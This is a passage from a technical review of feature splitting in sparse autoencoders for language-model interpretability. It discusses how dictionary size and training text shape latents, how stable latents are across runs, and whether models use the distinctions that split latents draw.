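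$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)},$$

where $N$ is the dictionary size. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a dictionary ten times as large covers only 5.6 times as many features. The other new latents divide features that already had some.

It is uncertain which case applies to language models. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the firing frequencies of latents roughly follow a power law with exponents between 1.0 and 1.2, except for a sharp drop among the rarest. If features followed the same law, $\alpha$ would be at most 0.2, and common features would take a disproportionate share of the latents only if $\beta$ were smaller still. But feature frequencies may follow a different law, because dividing a common feature among many latents would change the measured frequencies.

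### The same dictionary on unfamiliar text

An SAE's dictionary depends on which latents fire together on its training text, as well as on how often each concept appears. Dorrell showed this by applying the SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small to text it had not been trained on and looking for pairs of latents that an optimal dictionary could not contain, such as a parent latent and a child that fires only when the parent does.

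The SAE was trained on OpenWebText. Dorrell found no such pairs on English Wikipedia, which is fairly similar, but found some on French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and code. In one pair, a latent for French loan words fires rarely on English text but widely on French text, where it is active whenever a second latent, for words like "as" and "like", is active. In English text, "as" often appears without a French loan word nearby, so the second latent can fire without the first. This never happens in the French text, so the pair becomes nested and therefore unstable.

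The parent latent fires on stray spaces in prose and on indentation in code. Its child fires within nested indentation in code but on islands and beaches in web text, so anyone who named the child from web text would be badly wrong about what it does on code.

These pairs show that the dictionary's divisions suit the combinations that occur in its own text. Refitting the SAE to French or code should change those divisions, because the objective removes nested pairs. Dorrell did not refit it, so the test can't show which latents would replace those pairs. The number of unstable pairs also rose when Dorrell used activations from other layers on the same text. A failed test therefore means that the activations have changed, whether because of the text or the layer.

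### Refitting the SAE to different text

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues fitted two new SAEs to the same model to find out which distinctions depend on the text. The model was Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot model that refuses some harmful requests. They trained one SAE on the Pile and the other on a collection of chatbot conversations. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. The table shows how much variance each explained on both kinds of text.

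| Text used to fit the SAE | Variance explained on conversations | Variance explained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

Each SAE did better on its own kind of text by about six percentage points. The difference was much larger for the "refusal direction", which earlier research had found in chatbot models by subtracting the average activation at the end of harmless requests from the average at the end of harmful ones. A single latent from the conversation SAE approximated this direction so well that it took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to do better.

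The conversation SAE had one latent that fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and another that did the same, often for sexual content. The closest latent in the Pile SAE seemed to respond to harm in general, including words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Kissane and colleagues suggest that the Pile contains plenty of harmful subject matter but few harmful requests, so a separate latent for requests would be a poor use of a limited dictionary. Harmful requests are common enough in the conversation text to make the finer distinction useful.

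They also fitted SAEs to the base model, which had no chat training. A base-model SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than a chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. For reconstructing this direction, the SAE's training text therefore mattered more than the model's chat training. The result doesn't show that the text matters more than the model's training as a whole, because both versions of the model had already learned from a large body of text. The experiment also used only one small model and one SAE for each combination of model and text.

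SAEs trained on medical text show a similar contrast. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) fitted SAEs to layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope, Google's public SAEs for the same models, which were trained on general text. The medical SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance and had latents for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and hair cells in the ear. Many of the Gemma Scope latents the paper lists respond to ordinary words in medical passages, such as "often", "get" or "a" and "an".

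The frequency rule explains how a dictionary of ordinary size can have such specific latents. Suppose a disease appears once in 10 million tokens of general text, and all the mentions are in the 1% of that text that is medical. In purely medical text, the disease appears once in 100,000 tokens. A dictionary fitted on medical text could then have a latent for the disease with about 100,000 live latents, while one fitted on general text would need about 10 million.

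The two sets of SAEs came from different training runs with different settings, so the text may not account for the whole gap. The medical contrast is also less clear than the best examples suggest. One medical latent fires on "prolapse" in both heart valves and the uterus, apparently because of the shared word, and one Gemma Scope latent responds specifically to medical imaging. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) is better controlled. For each model, its SAEs differ only in whether their 2.1 billion tokens of Wikipedia text are in English or spread evenly over 21 languages.

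O'Neill and colleagues argue that narrower text also reduces feature splitting, but their main comparisons measure reconstruction and interpretability, not splitting. If the dictionary stays the same size, narrower text seems at least as likely to increase splitting. Restricting the text to medicine makes fine medical distinctions more frequent, so dividing medical topics among more latents lowers the training loss more, and keeping latents for other topics lowers it less.

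### How much would change anyway

Researchers need to know how much a dictionary changes when the text stays the same before they attribute a change to different text. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) fitted pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its match in the other SAE. They generated one of the datasets by prompting the model with only its start-of-text marker. The other datasets in the next table contain instructions and answers, which differ from the text that Pythia models were trained on.

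| Text used to fit both SAEs | Latents shared, Pythia-1.4B | Latents shared, Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own output | 71% | 29% |
| Alpaca instructions | 71% | 22% |
| Open-Instruct | 71% | 22% |
| FLAN instructions | 61% | 13% |

The researchers conclude that text unlike the model's training data makes a dictionary less reproducible. The evidence is mixed, since two of the instruction sets made no difference on the smaller model, and the model's own output did no better than ordinary web text. On five other models, dictionaries fitted on the model's own output had fewer shared latents than those fitted on the Pile, and on four of the five they also had fewer than those fitted on a second web collection.

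For the largest of these, Llama 3.1 8B, two SAEs fitted to the same text shared only 9% to 11% of their latents. A pair fitted to different text could therefore look almost completely different even if the text had no effect. But Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty, like those in the refusal experiment, vary less between runs than TopK SAEs.

Counting shared latents may also exaggerate the differences between dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that latents that don't recur individually across runs tend to lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do. Two runs can therefore divide the same region of activation space in different ways. To show an effect of the text, researchers should fit several SAEs to each kind of text and check whether the dictionaries differ more between texts than between runs on the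 same text.

### What a changed dictionary says about the model

Even a reliable difference between dictionaries is ambiguous, because changing the text changes which activations the model produces as well as how often they occur. On code, a model may track open brackets and nested blocks, which prose rarely requires. An SAE fitted to prose would lack latents for these, and one fitted to code might lack latents for irony or grief. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so a missing latent doesn't show that the model can't represent the distinction.

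The refusal experiment avoids part of this problem because the researchers computed the refusal direction directly from the model's activations, without an SAE. They therefore knew the model separated harmful from harmless requests, and could conclude that the Pile SAE had missed the distinction. The same check would work for other splits. If a dictionary has one latent for both algebra and geometry, a simple classifier trained on the activations can test whether the model separates them.

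Researchers could also change how often each SAE sees a text while keeping the texts fixed. They would record the model's activations on one collection, then fit several SAEs that sample the mathematical passages at different rates. Every SAE would learn from the same set of activations, so only frequency could explain a consistent difference between them. If algebra and geometry split at a smaller dictionary size whenever mathematics is more common in the sample, frequency determines when the split appears, even though the model's activations for the two subjects are the same. In a 2024 experiment that comes close to this design, cited by Kissane and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE's training mixture and found more latents on that subject.

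## Does the model use the distinctions that splitting draws?

The model uses at least some of the distinctions that splitting draws. In the best-documented cases, the narrower latents make different next tokens more likely, and the differences make sense. Other splits may divide the activations in ways that don't matter to later layers. No published study seems to have measured how common each kind of split is. Most tests can't distinguish the two kinds, because latents that split from the same parent usually point in similar directions, so they have similar effects whether or not the model uses the difference between them.

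### Effects on the next token

SAE training has no access to the model's output, so Bricken and colleagues count it as evidence about the model when a latent's effect on predictions fits the text it fires on. The effect is easy to calculate in their one-layer transformer. The model gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, its effect on the logits is approximately

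$$\ell_i \approx W_{\text{unembed}}\,W_{\text{down}}\,d_i ,$$

leaving out a normalisation step. $W_{\text{down}}$ converts the MLP's activations into its output, and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ converts the residual stream into logits. Each entry of $\ell_i$ is the amount by which one unit of the latent's activation raises one token's logit. The researchers also set latents to zero, or held them at a high value while the model generated text, and the results agreed with the calculation.

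To check more latents than they could read themselves, they gave a language model each latent's explanation and asked whether the latent promotes a given token. The language model was right 74% of the time for latents, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

The table shows their main example of how splitting changes these effects.

| Text on which the latent fires | Latents in the dictionary | Words it makes more likely after "the" |
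|---|---|---|
| Mathematical prose | 512 | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| Machine learning | 16,384 | dataset, classifier |
| Abstract algebra and topology | 16,384 | quotient, subgroup |
| Gravitation and field theory | 16,384 | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

The narrower latents promote nouns from their own fields, so the model must distinguish these fields when it predicts the next word. The SAE objective alone could not produce this pattern. The distinction may still come from co-occurrence in the text, since "dataset" often follows "the" in machine learning papers, but the model has learned it and uses it.

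Bricken and colleagues make a related argument about latents that fire on every "P" at the start of a word. The model can learn which tokens usually follow "P" without using its MLP, because the embedding of "P" also reaches the output directly. An MLP feature that fires on every "P" would therefore add little. They think that the MLP instead has many features for "P" in different contexts, which a small dictionary merges into one latent. If so, splitting brings the dictionary closer to the model's own features. But their model with shuffled weights also had many single-token latents, so a latent that fires on every "P" can be explained without this merging.

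Wider dictionaries also preserve more of the information the model uses for prediction. When the researchers replaced the MLP's activations with a dictionary's reconstructions, 4,096 latents kept 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction, and 131,072 kept 94.5%. Some of the improvement may come from latents for entirely new features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) separates "novel" latents in a larger dictionary from those that resemble a latent in a smaller one. Measuring how much each group contributes to prediction would show how much of the improvement comes from refining existing latents.

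### Digits and letters in base64

The base64 example shows how the data and the model can both cause a split. The latents for digits and for letters promote mostly the same next tokens, but the digit latent promotes digits much less than the letter latent does.

Bricken and colleagues trace this to the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens before the model sees it. The tokeniser joins neighbouring digits, so it divides "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". After a single-digit token, the next token therefore cannot be a digit, even in a random string.

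This rule is a property of the tokenised text, and the model has learned to use it. An untrained transformer would also give digits and letters different activations, because they are different tokens, so an SAE could separate them even if the transformer had learned nothing. But nothing would lead an untrained model to make digits less likely after a digit. The difference in predictions is therefore strong evidence of learned computation, while the split alone is weak evidence.

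Even so, the model may have a general feature for base64, since the SAE objective would remove the general latent whether or not the model had one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a similar point about punctuation. The general category may be what matters to the model's behaviour, even if the dictionary has latents only for commas, full stops and question marks.

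### Structure that later layers ignore

Activations can contain structure that plays no part in the model's computation. Suppose a network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and adds them. In its data, $y$ always equals $x^2$, so the activations lie on a curve. An SAE could use each latent to represent a short stretch of the curve, and a wider SAE could divide the curve into shorter stretches. But the network would add the numbers in the same way if they lay off the curve. Either SAE would describe the activations accurately but reveal little about the computation.

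*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* warns that SAEs in general may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's computation. Shi and colleagues review a result that makes this concern more concrete. In 2024, Hänni and colleagues proved that a suitable random one-layer MLP makes every combination of two features readable from its activations, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. Being able to read a combination such as "the word *the*, in a physics text" from a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model uses it.

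The dictionary can also misrepresent how features combine. Suppose later layers read a verb's tense and number separately, from two perpendicular directions. An SAE can represent each verb with two latents, one for tense and one for number, or with a single latent for a combination such as "past plural". The training objective favours the combined latents because fewer of them need to be active. Each combined latent would fire on a real grammatical category, even though the model never uses the combinations as units.

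Researchers can identify latents that the model doesn't use by changing each one and checking whether the output changes. This test would not settle the example of the curve. Removing the latent for one stretch would change the sum, because the latent carries part of $x$ and $y$, even though the division into stretches is arbitrary.

Another reply is that combined latents are still useful. A person who knows what "past singular" and "past plural" do can work out the effect of "past" from what they have in common. This is a good defence of using SAEs to describe what information a model has, but researchers have to study the later layers to learn which latents to combine. A model's neurons are also hard to interpret, even though they contain all the information in its activations with no reconstruction error. Anyone who gives this reply also accepts the main point about feature splitting,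 that the boundaries between latents need not be boundaries in the model.

### Why split latents have similar effects

The earlier example of dogs and labradors shows why a sensible effect can be misleading. Ordinary dogs have the activation $p$ and labradors have $p + c$, and each kind has its own latent. If $A$ is the linear map from activations to logits, the labrador latent at its usual strength of $\sqrt{2}$ has the effect

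$$A\left(\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{p+c}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = Ap + Ac .$$

If the model does not use the difference between labradors and other dogs, $Ac$ is zero. But the latent still has the effect $Ap$, which might make words such as "leash" and "bark" more likely. A researcher who set the latent to zero would find a consistent effect that fits the latent's description, and might wrongly conclude that the model uses the category of labradors.

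The problem gets worse as the directions get closer. If two latents have a cosine of 0.9, 81% of each one's squared length lies along the other, and the perpendicular part has a length of only 0.44. Comparing their whole effects would mostly measure the part they share. In Chanin and colleagues' absorption experiment, zeroing the "short" latent affected the model's judgement of the first letter only because the latent contained some of the general "starts with S" direction.

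A better test would change only the part in which the latents differ. In the example, researchers could remove $c$ from labrador tokens and leave $p$ in place. They would need to compare the effect with that of removing equally large components in other directions, because almost any change to an activation has some effect.

Researchers could also swap latents, replacing the machine learning latent on "the" in a machine learning paper with the algebra latent at the same strength. If the model uses the distinction, "dataset" should become less likely and "quotient" more likely. Bricken and colleagues did not report this swap, but their lists of the words each latent promotes provide similar evidence. In a one-layer model, the difference between two latents' effects on the logits is approximately the effect of the difference between their directions, so the sensible differences between the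 lists can't come only from what the directions share. The same is true of the latents for digits and letters in base64. However, the researchers selected these cases as examples, so they don't show how common such splits are.

A systematic version of the test should give the most weight to tokens that could plausibly come next. Bricken and colleagues found two latents, in separately trained models, that fire on abbreviations for the journal *PLOS ONE*. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, and both strongly promote the full stop that comes next. Yet the correlation between their full lists of logit effects is negative, because their effects on other tokens are mostly interference. Two split latents could likewise appear to have different effects because they differ on tokens that never occur in that position.

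In deeper models, researchers also need to test each latent in many contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the same intervention can have different, sometimes opposite, effects on different inputs. It argues that a latent can make a coherent contribution without always pushing the logits in the same direction. Finding that split latents differ in a single text, or that they don't, is therefore weak evidence about whether the model uses the distinction.

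Training a second SAE on the first SAE's decoder directions might help isolate the differences. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* calls the resulting features meta-latents. If one meta-latent represented "dog" and another "labrador", researchers could intervene on each separately. They would still have to test the effects, because the second SAE is also trained without information about later layers.

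Features may have similar directions because of how the model uses them. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a model places features close together when they should have similar effects. For example, features for full stops in different contexts should all predict a space followed by a capital letter. If so, what the latents share reflects something the model does, even if the differences between them don't matter.

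### Latents that differ from run to run

If an SAE divides activations arbitrarily, another run may divide them differently. Gerasimov and colleagues tested how often latents recur across runs, and whether those that don't matter for prediction. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. The SAEs received the same activations in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

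For each latent in one SAE, the researchers calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a similar direction:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(w_i, w_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big].$$

The term in the sum is 1 if SAE $k$ has a latent whose cosine with latent $i$ is at least 0.7, and 0 otherwise. The researchers called a latent stable if this share was at least 95%, and unstable if it was at most 5%. About half the latents were stable and a tenth were unstable.

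To find out which latents matter, the researchers removed some from the reconstruction and passed the result through the rest of the model. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. By the average frequencies, this removed more firings in total, yet it did much less damage to both reconstruction and next-token prediction. The lower frequency of unstable latents therefore doesn't explain their weak effect.

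Many unstable latents respond to spelling. Their explanations include "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words", whereas those of stable latents include the phrases "so as to" and "no longer". The word "substring" appears in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 32% of explanations for stable latents and 4% for unstable ones. A language model given only the explanations could tell the two kinds apart 88% of the time.

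Recurrence across runs also separates trained from untrained models, which auto-interpretability scores do not do reliably. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, and most latents were unstable. This counts against the simplest account of untrained models, that every run gives the same common tokens their own latents. Each run may instead group the tokens differently, because 16,384 latents are too few for each of about 50,000 tokens to have its own.

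The researchers measured stability at three dictionary sizes in nine layers across GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, but they didn't track splits from smaller to larger dictionaries. If most splits were arbitrary, one might expect wider dictionaries to be much less stable. As the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell in four layers and rose in five. It fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2, but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M. The share of stable latents fell in seven of the nine layers, usually by less than ten percentage points.

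This measure can miss arbitrary splits. The latents for labradors and for other dogs have a cosine similarity of 0.71, which would count as a match, so two runs could divide the dogs differently and still seem to agree. Stability also depends on the SAE objective. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty and a similar number of active latents had only 0.3% unstable latents, although they reconstructed the activations less well.

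A model may still use the region around an unstable latent, because the unstable latents from different runs occupy similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions, in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a shared plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 features in almost every run. They also found the plane but divided it differently each time, so a typical latent in the plane recurred in only about a quarter of the other runs. A model might use such a plane without using any particular division of it.

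Stability doesn't prove that the model uses a latent either, because Makelov and colleagues found that latents without clear meaning also resembled each other across runs. The experiment that removes latents is therefore better evidence about use. It shows that some latents in the dictionary contribute little to prediction, but not how many of them came from splitting.

### Reading effects from the weights

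Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, infer a latent's role from the weights of the SAE and the model, without running the model on any text. They multiply the latent's encoder vector by the token embeddings to find which tokens should activate it, and its decoder direction by the unembedding to find which tokens it should promote. They call a latent semantic if the ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and embedding, and a few tokens score clearly higher than the rest.

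By the test on promoted tokens, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models were semantic, though the exact share depends on thresholds the researchers chose. To check the predictions, they set semantic latents to zero in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured the change in the logit of each latent's top token. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic latent of similar size that fired at the same position. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median logit change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic latents and at most 0.13 for the others.

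This confirms that the weights predict a latent's effect. It doesn't show that the model uses the distinctions between split latents, because the comparison latent was unrelated and the researchers measured the effect on the semantic latent's best token. A labrador latent that promoted "leash" would pass this test even if its effect came entirely from the direction it shares with other dog latents.

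A latent's effect on the output may match its description because of the model's architecture alone, without any training. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding. In an untrained model with this design, the activation for "vegetables" would contain some of that word's embedding, so a latent for it would tend to promote "vegetables" as the next token. This may help explain why semantic latents are common in Gemma's early layers but almost absent from those of Llama, which has separate matrices. The explanation doesn't apply to Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, because its latents act through the MLP's output weights, which would be random without training.

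The other latents may have effects that a list of promoted tokens does not show. Liu and Deng also calculated how each latent affects the next layer's attention. Some latents strongly influence which earlier positions an attention head reads from. In the median pair, removing one of these latents changed the head's attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison latent. Split latents that promote the same tokens could still differ in how they affect attention, so a complete test would have to measure both promoted tokens and attention.

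They suggest that feature splitting may explain why latents with a specialised role in attention were rarer in Llama. By their main criterion, 54% of latents in Gemma-2-9B had such a role as queries, compared with 10% in Llama-3.1-8B, whose dictionary was twice as large. They suppose that one latent with direction $v$ splits into two with directions $\alpha v$ and $(1-\alpha)v$. Each would then have only a fraction of the original score and might fall below the threshold.

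They present this as a hypothesis, and it has two weaknesses. First, their derivation omits the measurement's normalisation step, which rescales each direction to a standard size, so the factor $\alpha$ would cancel. Second, their example describes two copies of one latent that fire together, whereas feature splitting usually produces narrower latents that fire on different inputs. On an input about a labrador, the labrador latent contributes all of $p$ by itself, so splitting need not weaken the effect on the model.

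### Training on the model's predictions

Instead of testing latents after training, researchers can include the model's predictions in the training objective. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* does this by replacing the reconstruction error with a measure of how much the SAE changes the model's output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

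Here $y$ is the model's usual next-token distribution, and $\hat y$ is the distribution it produces when the SAE's output replaces the activations. The KL divergence measures how much the two differ. Training changes only the SAE's weights.

In the dog example, this objective removes the reason to split if the model ignores $c$. One latent along $p$ would give the right predictions for all dogs, so adding a separate labrador latent would not reduce the loss. If the model uses $c$, the L1 penalty still favours one latent for labradors over two that fire together. End-to-end training should therefore prevent splits that have no effect on the output, but it can still split features the model uses into exclusive categories.

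An end-to-end SAE might also produce the right output through different computations from the original model's. To discourage this, the researchers trained a version that also has to reproduce the activations in later layers. The table compares three SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that have similar effects on the model's predictions.

| Training objective | Active latents per token | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
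|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reconstruction | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, with later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The version that also reconstructs later layers needed about 40% fewer live latents than the standard SAE and damaged the model's predictions slightly less. Its latents were at least as easy to interpret. Much of the standard dictionary therefore seems to represent details that matter little for predicting the next token. For example, one direction in layer 10 has little effect on the output. The standard SAE reconstructs it well, while this end-to-end version mostly leaves it out.

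To check for a change in splitting, they also measured the cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. This similarity averaged 0.166 lower in the end-to-end SAE than in the standard one, and 0.04 lower in the version with later layers. They interpret this as less splitting. The standard SAE's larger number of live latents does not explain the difference, because similarity tended to fall as that number rose.

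The smaller difference is probably the better guide to what the model uses. The plain end-to-end SAE learned quite different latents with different random seeds and reproduced later activations much less well, so its dictionary may partly reflect different ways of producing the same output. The version that was also trained to match later activations was consistent across seeds. Cosine similarity measures splitting only indirectly, so a direct test would still have to match latents between end-to-end SAEs of several sizes.

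Parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues used in the experiment described earlier, goes further by dividing up the model's weights. Unlike the number of latents, the number of weight parts in use may have levelled off there because the parts share a fixed set of weights. If some weights process all dogs, a separate part for labradors cannot have its own copy of them. An SAE has no such restriction, so its latents for labradors and other dogs can both include $p$.

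Researchers could combine the two methods by recording which weight parts the model needs when each latent fires. If the model needs different parts for "the" in algebra than for "the" in machine learning, it processes the two contexts differently. If it needs the same parts for both latents, the split might still reflect different inputs to the same computation, so researchers would also need to swap the latents and check whether the predictions change.
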